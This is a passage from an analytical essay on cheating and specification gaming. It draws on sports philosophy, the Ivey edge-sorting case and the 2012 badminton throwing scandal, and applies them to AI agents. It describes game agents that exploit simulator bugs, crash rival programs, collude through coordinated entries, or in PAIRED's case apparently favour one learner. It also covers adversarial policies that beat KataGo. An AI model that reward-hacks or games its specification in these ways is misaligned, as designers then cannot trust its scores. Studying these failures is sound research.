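Suits is the best-known defender of the idea that rules define a game. On his account, constitutive rules prohibit the most efficient means of reaching the pre-lusory goal, and players accept them only so that they can play. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He holds that someone who breaks a constitutive rule has stopped playing and so cannot win.

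Taken literally, this would mean that a basketball game ends at the first foul. Suits allowed for rules with a fixed penalty, which a hockey player may sensibly accept in order to break the rule. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, distinguishes two ways in which rules can forbid something. Chess rules specify every permissible move, so an illegal knight move is void, like an invalid will. In soccer or hockey, a foul is illegitimate but still part of the game, and the referee penalises it. Referees also miss some violations, so MacRae concludes that cheats sometimes win, even if we don't honour them.

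In most games that programs play, the software refuses any move it doesn't recognise as legal, so an agent can't break the rules as programmed. It can still break the rules that people had in mind for the players, because the two differ wherever the code has a bug. The StarCraft code, for example, let soldiers walk out of the area in which the agents controlled them. If the code were the rulebook, this would have been a legitimate manoeuvre, and no agent could ever cheat in a simulator. Foerster's team evidently disagreed. Even a written rulebook can exist in several versions, which became a point of dispute when researchers attacked a Go program.

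### Acts the rules do not mention

Another weakness of the premise that whatever the rules allow is permitted is that no rulebook covers acts that nobody thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) includes an example that the philosopher J. S. Russell took from an 1887 baseball game. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just scored when he got in the way of the Brooklyn catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules prohibited only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack was no longer a base runner once he had crossed home plate. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. Russell defends the umpire on the grounds that baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, and that a ruling in Mack's favour would have turned the game into a long wrestling match. The league's officials let the decision stand, and the rules later changed.

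Fred D'Agostino argued in an influential 1981 paper that every game has an "ethos", a set of unofficial conventions that fill such gaps by determining how people apply the rules in practice. For example, soccer players kick the ball out of play when someone is hurt, although no written rule requires it, and amateurs often drop the offside rule in casual games.

*Cheaters Never Prosper?* (Hemmingsen, 2020) draws on D'Agostino to sort players' acts into three groups. Permissible acts follow the formal rules. Impermissible but acceptable acts break the rules but still count as part of the game, as many spectators think a deliberate foul in soccer does. Unacceptable acts break the rules and fall outside the game. The exploits that programs find often belong in a fourth group of acts that break no written rule but are still unacceptable, such as Mack's obstruction.

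An ethos in this sense is more than a habit of play. Professional poker players seldom bet much more than the pot. Libratus ignored this habit, but nobody accused it of wrongdoing, because nobody had treated the habit as a convention about how to apply the rules.

Another way to fill the gaps is to ask which skills a game exists to test. In 2000, Cesar Torres divided the skills of a sport into two kinds. Constitutive skills, such as dribbling and passing in basketball, give the game its character. Restorative skills, such as shooting free throws, return the game to normal play after someone breaks a rule. In *What counts as part of a game?* (2018), Torres defends this division against criticisms from Gunnar Breivik and Robert Simon. The division gives a reason to dislike deliberate fouls even when the fouling team takes the full penalty, because they replace a contest of passing and moving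 with a contest of free throws.

The same idea explains the objection to the runaway StarCraft soldiers better than any rule does. The benchmark's battles are meant to test whether a team of agents can learn to coordinate, and these agents won without coordinating. But the idea has to be applied carefully, because a new tactic often reveals that a game tests a skill players had overlooked. Before Libratus, few people would have called coping with a bet of twenty times the pot a poker skill. Critics of Russell's approach also complain that such principles are too vague to guide decisions.

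### The formalist reply

Formalists, who define games by their written rules alone, object that unwritten norms are vague. *The True Nature of Cheating* (2008) describes conventions as differing between places and groups and changing over time. One convention in most college sports is that players shake hands after the game, and failing to do so is bad form but brings no penalty. People who race through video games keep separate rankings for runs with and without glitches, so using the same bug counts as cheating in one ranking and expertise in the other. A developer also can't train an agent to follow a norm that nobody can state.

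Conventions can be bad as well as vague. Critics of D'Agostino point out that a team might have a convention of never passing the ball to a black player, and that his theory seems to offer no grounds for rejecting it. A norm is not worth building into a program just because players share it.

These are serious objections, but written rules have some of the same problems. A rule that requires players to use their best efforts is about as vague as most conventions, yet sports bodies enforce it. Formalists also need conventions to explain which written rules are in force, such as whether offside applies in a casual game in the park. *Formalism Conventionalized* accepts this and defends Suits's definition by adding an account of how players use conventions to pick out and adapt their rules. And some acts can clearly violate a norm even if its limits are unclear, as the umpire in 1887 evidently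 thought.

For people who set tasks for programs, the reply is most useful as advice to write the norms down beforehand. A poker agent trained only on chips won and lost cannot learn the game's ethos, because its training includes the score and the legal actions but nothing else about how people expect the game to be played. If it breaks an unwritten norm, the fault is in the specification, and it would be odd to accuse the agent of poor sportsmanship.

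### Four things an agent can exploit

The premise that players may exploit their opponents' choices is the most secure of the three. Its problem is that it supports a narrower conclusion than the one people draw from it. We say that an agent "exploited its opponent" when it profited from the opponent's decisions, but also when it profited from

- the software that the opponent runs on;
- the scoring or the tournament format;
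- the simulator in which both of them play.

A permission to exploit decisions doesn't extend to any of these, although some games may permit them for other reasons.

The best-known attack on an opponent's software appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an earlier collection by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many others, to which Dharna and colleagues wrote a sequel. In 1997, students in an AI course at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which repeatedly copies the most successful candidates with small random changes. Its way of encoding moves let it choose squares extremely far away, and it evolved to make such a move right away, which won many games. The rival programs expanded their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of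 memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

The move was arguably legal on an infinite board, but it was worthless as tic-tac-toe, since it would have given an opponent using pencil and paper a free turn. One could still argue that the rivals deserved to lose, because crashing on a legal move is a defect and the course was for people who write programs. Under Torres's approach, the results were fair if the tournament was meant to test reliability as well as how well the programs played. If it was meant to test only how well they played, the crashes were no evidence of good play.

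In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton exploited the format of a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. The contest marked twenty years since the political scientist Robert Axelrod published *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a book based on his own tournaments of the game. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The organisers allowed multiple entries, and Southampton submitted 60 of the 223 programs. Its programs opened with a fixed sequence of moves to recognise each other. One then cooperated in every round while its partner defected and scored 5 points each time. Against outsiders, the programs that played this supporting role always defected to hold down their opponents'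 scores.

The arithmetic is easy to work out if we ignore the opening moves. A leader earns 5 points a round from a helper, while an outsider can earn at most 1. If helpers make up a fraction *h* of the field, they give the leader an average advantage per round of at least

$$5h-1h=4h$$

over an outsider who does equally well against everyone else. With helpers in a fifth of the matches, that is 0.8 points a round, in a game where steady cooperation pays 3. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its helpers finished near the bottom.

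The leaders exploited the choices of their own teammates, which were programmed to let them do so. The programs did exactly what the Southampton team intended, so they did not game their designers' specification. If there was any specification gaming, the team did it by gaming the organisers' contest. The team and the organisers wanted different things, and whether an entry misbehaved depends on which of them we call the designer. The organisers let the result stand. When they held the contest again in 2005, they included a competition limited to one entry per participant.

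Programs can develop a similar arrangement without anyone planning it. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a training method in which one program, the challenger, creates tasks for two learners, the protagonist and the antagonist. The challenger's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which should encourage it to find tasks that are hard but possible. In a test on a simulated robot, the challenger applied physical forces to the robot's joints. It appeared to tell the learners apart, pushing the protagonist noticeably harder while making things easy for the antagonist. The researchers never fully worked out how it recognised them, but the antagonist may have learned to return to positions that identified it. As in Southampton's case, the scoring rewarded a pair of programs for widening a score gap that was supposed to measure something else.

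The runaway StarCraft agents exploited the simulator. Their advantage came from the built-in AI that took over their soldiers, much as a language model might take forbidden help from a chess program. Dharna and colleagues distinguish reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from reward hacking that exploits a badly constrained environment, and they treat the runaway soldiers as the second kind. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment specify the task together. The distinction still matters in practice, because designers have to fix the reward in one case and the environment in the other.

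To find out what an agent is exploiting, it helps to ask what would remove its advantage.

| What the agent exploits | Case | A change that would remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's decisions | The Zealots' ambush | Enemies that search for the hidden soldiers |
| The opponent's software | The distant tic-tac-toe move | Rivals that store only the occupied squares |
| The tournament format | Southampton's helpers | One entry per team |
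| The simulator | The runaway StarCraft soldiers | A boundary that soldiers cannot cross |

Decisions and software are hard to separate when the opponent is itself a program. The Zerglings that stood idle after killing the decoys were also following flawed code, but they kept playing, badly, while the tic-tac-toe programs stopped playing altogether. Even this difference isn't decisive. A chess player may complicate the position hoping that the opponent will run out of time, and nobody minds, because the clock is part of chess. If the organisers of the tic-tac-toe tournament had announced a memory limit as part of the game, the distant move would have looked more like ordinary time pressure.

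### Badminton players who tried to lose

Sports officials and judges have had to rule on similar exploits by people. At the 2012 London Olympics, group-stage results in the women's badminton doubles determined who would meet in the knockout stage. According to the BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012), two pairs that had already qualified, one Chinese and one South Korean, knew that the winners of their match would face another strong Chinese pair. If the Chinese players lost, the two Chinese pairs could meet only in the final.

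Both sides made basic errors, the longest rally of the first game lasted four shots, and the crowd jeered. The South Koreans won 21–14, 21–11. A later match between another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair went much the same way. The referee showed a black card, which meant disqualification, but withdrew it when the Indonesians protested.

The next day, the Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs. Its *London 2012* (2012) lists two charges under the federation's code of conduct: "not using one's best efforts to win a match", and conduct "clearly abusive or detrimental to the sport". The federation rejected a South Korean appeal, and the Indonesians withdrew theirs.

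The ruling depended on what the players were trying to do, not on any illegal shot. In each match the opponents were also accused of trying to lose, so it would be strange to call them victims. On Suits's definition, playing a game means attempting to reach its goal, so a pair that tries to lose has stopped playing the match, even though it may be playing the tournament well. Formalists can accept the charge about effort because the rule was in writing. Charging players with harming the sport comes much closer to enforcing an ethos.

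Applying the rule about effort took some judgement too. Yu Yang, one of the Chinese players, said that she and her partner were saving energy for the knockout rounds. Runners who are sure to qualify from a heat often ease off before the line, and few people call it misconduct. Southampton's helpers went further than any of the badminton players by sacrificing their own results in every match, but their contest had no rule that each entry must try to win.

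The federation also changed the format. In November 2012 it decided to keep the groups but hold another draw for the pairs that finished second, according to the Associated Press' *Badminton reacts to scandal with draw change* (2012). A pair that lost on purpose at the next Olympics could therefore no longer be sure whom it would meet. A designer whose program had thrown matches would gain little from disqualifying it, but would need to make a similar fix.

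### Edge-sorting at a casino

The professional gambler Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million at the London casino Crockfords over two days in August 2012. The casino refused to pay, and the UK Supreme Court decided the case in *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords* (2017). Ivey was playing Punto Banco, a form of baccarat in which gamblers bet on which of two hands, "player" or "banker", will come closer to a total of nine. The outcome is normally pure chance, and the odds give the casino an advantage of a little over one per cent.

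Ivey overcame that advantage by edge-sorting. The pattern on the back of each card was less than a millimetre closer to one long edge than to the other. He could not use this flaw at first, because all the cards shared it. His companion, Cheung Yin Sun, then asked the croupier to turn the "good" cards one way and the others another way as she exposed them, supposedly for luck. The croupier did so without realising that the sevens, eights and nines now faced differently from the rest. Ivey asked to keep the same cards, and had earlier asked for machine shuffling because a machine would not rotate the cards. From then on, he could tell whether the first card of a hand was high before he placed his bet.

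The first card always went to the player position, so a high first card favoured a bet on player. While the croupier was still sorting the cards, Ivey bet on player 23 times and a high card came 8 times. In the next five completed rounds through the cards that night, a high card came on 105 of his 127 bets on player, or 83 per cent. Three ranks out of thirteen count as high, so someone guessing would have got a high card about 23 per cent of the time. The court said that using the method perfectly would give a long-run advantage of about 6.5 per cent.

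Ivey freely admitted all this at the trial, and the judge accepted that he sincerely believed it was fair. His lawyers argued that cheating requires dishonesty and that he had not been dishonest. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Lord Hughes wrote that a runner who trips a rival is clearly cheating, though people might not call it dishonest. He declined to define cheating, but thought it normally involves a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is objectively improper given the nature of the game and its rules, "formal or informal". A player's belief that an act is fair therefore doesn't determine whether it is cheating.

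The decision depended on how Ivey had obtained his advantage. Random, unknown cards are essential to Punto Banco, and the court found that Ivey "took positive steps to fix the deck". He would plainly have been cheating if he had secretly rearranged the cards himself, and he got the same result by misleading the croupier. Her agreement to turn the cards did not help his case, because she did not know what she was agreeing to. Lord Hughes accepted that merely noticing a difference between the card backs and taking advantage of it might not be cheating.

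That last distinction is hard to apply to games of skill, where players constantly arrange conditions in their favour. The Zealots arranged their ambush by sending out decoys. Lord Hughes noted that a misleading lead is part of bridge, and that what is cheating in one game may be legitimate competition in another. Ivey lost his case because he had removed the element of chance that his game was supposed to depend on.

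Hemmingsen also starts from the fact that games such as baccarat test no skill, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that no tactic can undermine the skill such a game exists to test, because there is none. For people who play purely for the prize, the only ethos left is winning it, so a cheat who deceives the judge into handing over the prize has broken the rules but is still playing the game. This argument seems to overlook that the casino was offering a bet at known odds. Even on Hemmingsen's terms, Ivey's position is doubtful, because Crockfords investigated before paying and never handed over the winnings.

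The ruling applies only partly to programs. Its objective standard is useful because we can judge whether an advantage is improper in a given game without knowing what the agent believed. Its requirement of a deliberate act is harder to apply to the tic-tac-toe network, which showed no sign of knowing that distant moves crashed its rivals. Evolution kept the habit because it won games. So the network may not have cheated, but it still gamed the students' specification if they wanted a program that played tic-tac-toe well.

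## A test case: programs trained to defeat one Go program

An adversarial policy is a policy trained to defeat one opponent, often without playing well in general. Researchers train such policies to find weaknesses in programs that look strong, much as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's exploiters.

### Robots that won by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker for a win and penalising it for a loss or tie. Since the runner no longer learned, its habits became a fixed part of the blocker's environment. The blocker trained for less than 3 per cent as long as the runner had.

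An ordinary blocker from the original self-play won 47 per cent of its games against this runner, while the new one won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner, which could observe the blocker's joints, fell over without any contact.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a typical starting position. The blindfolded runner beat the collapsing blocker 99 per cent of the time, although it lost 78 per cent of its games to the ordinary blocker. The runner had therefore been falling because it could see the collapsing blocker. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls, because blockers that went limp or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of the time. The collapsing blocker had learned particular positions that disrupted the runner's policy.

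The trick was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one opponent fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other opponents, the adversary did worse than ordinary wrestlers. None of these robots were especially capable, so it may have been that only mediocre programs had such weaknesses.

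### Training against a frozen copy of KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose a much stronger opponent, KataGo, which was the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then checks those moves by looking ahead. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

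KataGo learned by playing against itself, but the adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the purpose was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The adversary also searched differently. A program in self-play can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies because it is playing itself. The adversary was playing KataGo, so on KataGo's turns its search sampled the reply from KataGo's network. The attackers therefore had to be able to run KataGo on any position, but they did not need access to its internal workings. These predictions did not account for KataGo's own search. A more accurate version ran KataGo's full search for every predicted reply, but this usually took too much computation.

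The adversary started against early versions of KataGo because it would have learned little from losing every game to a much stronger opponent. It moved on to a stronger version when it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the final network, Wang and colleagues gradually increased KataGo's search.

A high win rate would not have been enough to show that KataGo had a special weakness, because anyone who built a better Go player would also beat it. Wang and colleagues write that they would hesitate to call such a program an attack. They wanted non-transitivity: the adversary should beat KataGo but lose to players whom KataGo beats easily. In a transitive game, the players' ratings would then have to satisfy

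$$f(\text{adversary})>f(\text{KataGo})>f(\text{amateur})>f(\text{adversary}),$$

which is impossible. An adversary that meets the requirement must be winning because of how its play matches up with KataGo's, as paper does against rock.

Both adversaries played poorly against people. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat one of them by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the other by more than 250, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The stronger adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked at about novice level. It was at a disadvantage in these games because its search simulated KataGo's replies rather than a person's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

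### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

The first successful adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It took one corner of the board, let KataGo surround the rest, and scattered some weak stones inside KataGo's area. Go players call such stones dead, because KataGo could capture them at any time. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ends a game of Go.

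The researchers scored the games by a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The rules KataGo uses remove dead stones only where they could not survive even if their owner had unlimited free moves, and KataGo's area was not that secure. The adversary scored its corner, and KataGo got nothing for its much larger area. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. On average, it predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points, but it lost by 86.

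A little search was enough to defeat this attack. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent, or to 88 per cent if it used a model of KataGo's search that needed more computation. With 32 visits, the attack no longer worked. Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

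Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched KataGo. It builds a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. A human would see the danger in plenty of time to respond, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before. They call this the cyclic attack.

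| | Pass attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost, as a share of KataGo's | 0.13% | 14% |
| Win rate against KataGo without search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Win rate against KataGo with search | 15% at 8 visits | 95.7% at 4,096 visits, 72% at ten million |
| KataGo's mistake | Passing too early | Failing to save a ring of stones |
| Would it win if players removed dead stones? | No | Yes |

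The attack won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched program and 97.3 per cent against ordinary KataGo with the same search, so it did not depend on the patch. The result at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, but that much search takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and let it search each for a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move every time.

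### Did the pass attack beat KataGo or the rules?

Many Go players were unimpressed by the pass attack. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server forum, one player complained that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset". When people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo would have won easily if the games had been scored that way. The same player noted that one could make KataGo capture every dead stone before passing, but that people wouldn't enjoy playing against it.

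Other critics argued that KataGo had done what its users want. They said it passed when a sensible person would, and the adversary won by exploiting a difference between the rules people play by and the rules that make scoring easiest for a computer.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results support the critics. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random, and the passing patch ended this. Random moves can't outplay anyone, so these losses surely came from how the games ended and were scored.

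Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost "under the rules it was both trained and configured to use". KataGo trains on many sets of rules, and its network receives the current set as an input. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass in a more human way. The rules in their matches were at least as common in KataGo's training as any others, but KataGo's developer estimated that those rules made up only a few per cent of the training, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent including variants with irrelevant differences.

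The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake. It had the right rules, and a few visits of search were enough to show that passing would lose. But the critics are right that the mistake may not need fixing. The rules of the match determine whether KataGo lost, but not whether it has a defect, which depends on what people want it for. Someone who wants a pleasant practice partner, for example, loses nothing if KataGo doesn't clear away dead stones.

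It is also unclear whether the pass attack exploited the scoring or a weak opponent, because it needed both an unusual way of counting and a bad decision by KataGo. Changing the scoring could remove the attack's advantage, as with Southampton's helpers, but so could giving KataGo 32 visits, as one might improve any weak opponent.

The cyclic attack avoids this dispute because captured stones come off the board under every version of the rules, and KataGo loses the ring during play, before anyone has to agree about which stones are dead. Setting traps is an ordinary part of Go, so the attack doesn't break any unwritten convention either, and only better play by KataGo would remove the advantage.

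People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top human player beat practically anyone.

Other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either. These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs. One of the sceptics on the Go forum had wished for a "true" adversarial attack but doubted that one was possible. The cyclic attack appeared within weeks, and the thread's opening post now points readers to it.

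### Whether the adversary did what its designers wanted

Wang and colleagues wanted to find out whether KataGo had serious weaknesses, and the cyclic adversary showed that it did. The adversary's win rate also gives a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, which nobody can compute exactly for a game as large as Go. Its poor results against amateurs were part of the evidence that it had found a weakness specific to programs like KataGo, so they were not a defect.

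Suppose another team had run the same training to build a great Go player, reasoning that anything able to beat KataGo must be very strong. Its program would win 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman opponent but lose to a beginner. This would be specification gaming, even though the program won by legal moves and didn't rely on a scoring technicality. The program would have achieved one of the three aims described earlier, a very high score against its training opponent, but it would be a poor general player and easy to exploit. As with AlphaStar's exploiters and main agents, the only difference between this failure and the real experiment's success is the designer's aim.

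A high win rate could also mislead the testers. Another of Wang and colleagues' adversaries beat the patched KataGo by repeatedly steering it into a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. KataGo should have passed, but the patch prevented that, so it had to play on and destroy its own position. The same adversary lost to ordinary KataGo. Its wins revealed a fault in the researchers' patch, which was useful to know, but they did not show a weakness in KataGo itself.

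KataGo's misjudgment of rings is a different kind of failure. Its training rewarded winning, and it became extremely good at winning against itself, but rings seldom come up in those games, so it had little chance to learn about them. KataGo gained no reward by misjudging rings, so its failure is more like the laser-tag agents' overfitting than the StarCraft team's shield farming.

### Defences and new attacks

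Gleave and colleagues had already found that a program trained to resist one adversary could still lose to a new one. When they trained the runner further against the collapsing blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. They then trained a fresh blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new blocker still lay on the ground, but it now tripped the runner, which is closer to blocking.

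The same thing happened with KataGo. From December 2022 its developer, David Wu, started a small fraction of the self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions with rings. By May 2023 a KataGo network without search was winning 94 per cent of its games against the original adversary, according to *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's website. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against that network when the network used 4,096 visits. The adversary had moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

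Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed up with a larger study of three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Perfect play is out of reach in Go, so they set a lower standard for robustness. A robust program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of compute. They also hoped that a program could overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

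They first attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. As a second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. Finally, they used a different type of neural network.

All the results in this table come from new cyclic attacks.

| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
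| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version also lost to a new strategy, the "gift attack", which won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The gift was a blunder rather than another technicality, because most versions of Go have a rule of this kind, KataGo's network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. More search made the blunder less common.

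Nine rounds of attack and defence gave KataGo some protection. After each round it usually beat all the adversaries it had already met, and training the last adversary took about a quarter as much computation as the whole defence. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's training computation. It won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. All of these attacks still used rings. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against the next.

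The third defence tested a popular explanation for the weakness, that it comes from the convolutional networks Go programs have mostly used. These networks build up a picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) points out that the rings often extend over much of the board, so recognising them takes a global view. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this type to about the level of the best humans, and it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the new program at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only itself may never have reason to explore such positions.

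In late August 2026, the project that trains KataGo began switching its self-play to transformer networks. Its announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient but don't present them as a defence. The earlier experiment gives little reason to expect the switch alone to fix the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer might.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The attackers kept winning because they trained last, against a program that could no longer change. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might do better if it kept updating while its opponents were still learning to exploit it. An attacker could then no longer treat the opponent as a fixed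 part of the environment.

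## Opponents that are still learning

When an opponent keeps learning, an agent's action affects the current payoff and also what the opponent becomes. Suppose the two meet in *K* matches, and the opponent revises its policy after each one by some rule *L*. The agent's total payoff is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}u(\pi_k,\sigma_k),\qquad\text{where}\quad\sigma_{k+1}=L(\sigma_k,\pi_k).$$

The policy π*ₖ* affects the agent's score in match *k* and, because the opponent learns from that match, its scores in every later match too. Always playing paper beats the player who favors rock only until that player learns to throw scissors, so an agent that settled for a smaller advantage might keep it for longer. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how a learning opponent will change.

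An agent that can influence what its opponent learns can also raise its score by making the opponent a worse player. Whether the agent's designers would mind depends on why they included the opponent.

### A learning rule that looks one step ahead

Most learning agents ignore their influence on *L*. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such an agent a naive learner. Its policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ¹, and it repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its expected payoff *V*¹ fastest:

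$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Here δ is the step size, and the calculation treats the opponent's numbers, θ², as constant. The alternative, LOLA, assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own, of size η, and adds a term for the agent's influence on that step:

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

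The factor ∇_θ²*V*¹ measures how much agent 1 would gain or lose if the opponent's policy changed. The mixed derivative of *V*² measures how a change in agent 1's policy would change the opponent's next learning step. Their product gives the direction in which agent 1 should change its policy so that the opponent learns something that benefits agent 1.

Matching pennies is small enough to work this out by hand. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Let *x* be player 1's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and *y* the same for player 2. Then *V*¹ = *xy* and *V*² = −*xy*. A naive step changes *x* by δ*y*, while a LOLA step changes it by

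$$\delta\,(y-\eta x).$$

The extra term pulls *x* back towards zero, where player 1 shows each side equally often. A player who shows heads too often will soon face an opponent who has learned to show tails, and LOLA allows for this in advance. Two naive learners circle the equilibrium and drift away from it, but two LOLA learners spiral into it, provided their steps are not too large. When Foerster and colleagues ran a repeated version of the game, LOLA pairs ended up playing the equilibrium 98.8 per cent of the time and naive pairs never did.

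They also tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Naive pairs learned to defect and averaged −1.98. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, and 81 per cent of the time they learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Retaliating can lower a player's own score, but it makes cooperation the better policy for an opponent that is still learning. A naive learner's calculation leaves out that benefit.

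LOLA needs the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them based on its behaviour, and it works less well with estimates. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a small grid. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for agents that had to estimate them.

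### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Tit-for-tat rewards cooperation with an equal share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some simple strategies can enforce an unequal share. Game theorists had generally assumed that none could.

The result follows from a fact about long-run averages. Let player X look only at the previous round and cooperate with probability *p*_CC, *p*_CD, *p*_DC or *p*_DD, where the letters give X's last move and then Y's. Let *v*_CC and so on be the long-run share of rounds with each outcome. X cooperates in a share *v*_CC + *v*_CD of all rounds. We can also count X's cooperation by what happened the round before, which gives *p*_CC *v*_CC + *p*_CD *v*_CD + *p*_DC *v*_DC + *p*_DD *v*_DD. The two counts must agree, so

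$$(p_{CC}-1)v_{CC}+(p_{CD}-1)v_{CD}+p_{DC}v_{DC}+p_{DD}v_{DD}=0,$$

whatever Y does. X controls all four coefficients. Suppose X sets each of them to

$$\varphi\,\big[(x-P)-\chi\,(y-P)\big],$$

where *x* and *y* are now the two players' payoffs for that outcome, *P* is the payoff for mutual defection, and φ is a positive number small enough to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. The equation then becomes a relation between the players' average payoffs, *s*_X and *s*_Y:

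$$s_X-P=\chi\,(s_Y-P).$$

X's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is χ times Y's, and Y cannot change this ratio. When χ is above 1, the strategy is called an extortion strategy, and χ is its extortion factor.

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a factor of 3 and φ = 1/26, X plays as follows.

| Previous round | Payoffs to X and Y | (*x* − 1) − 3(*y* − 1) | Chance that X cooperates next |
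|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

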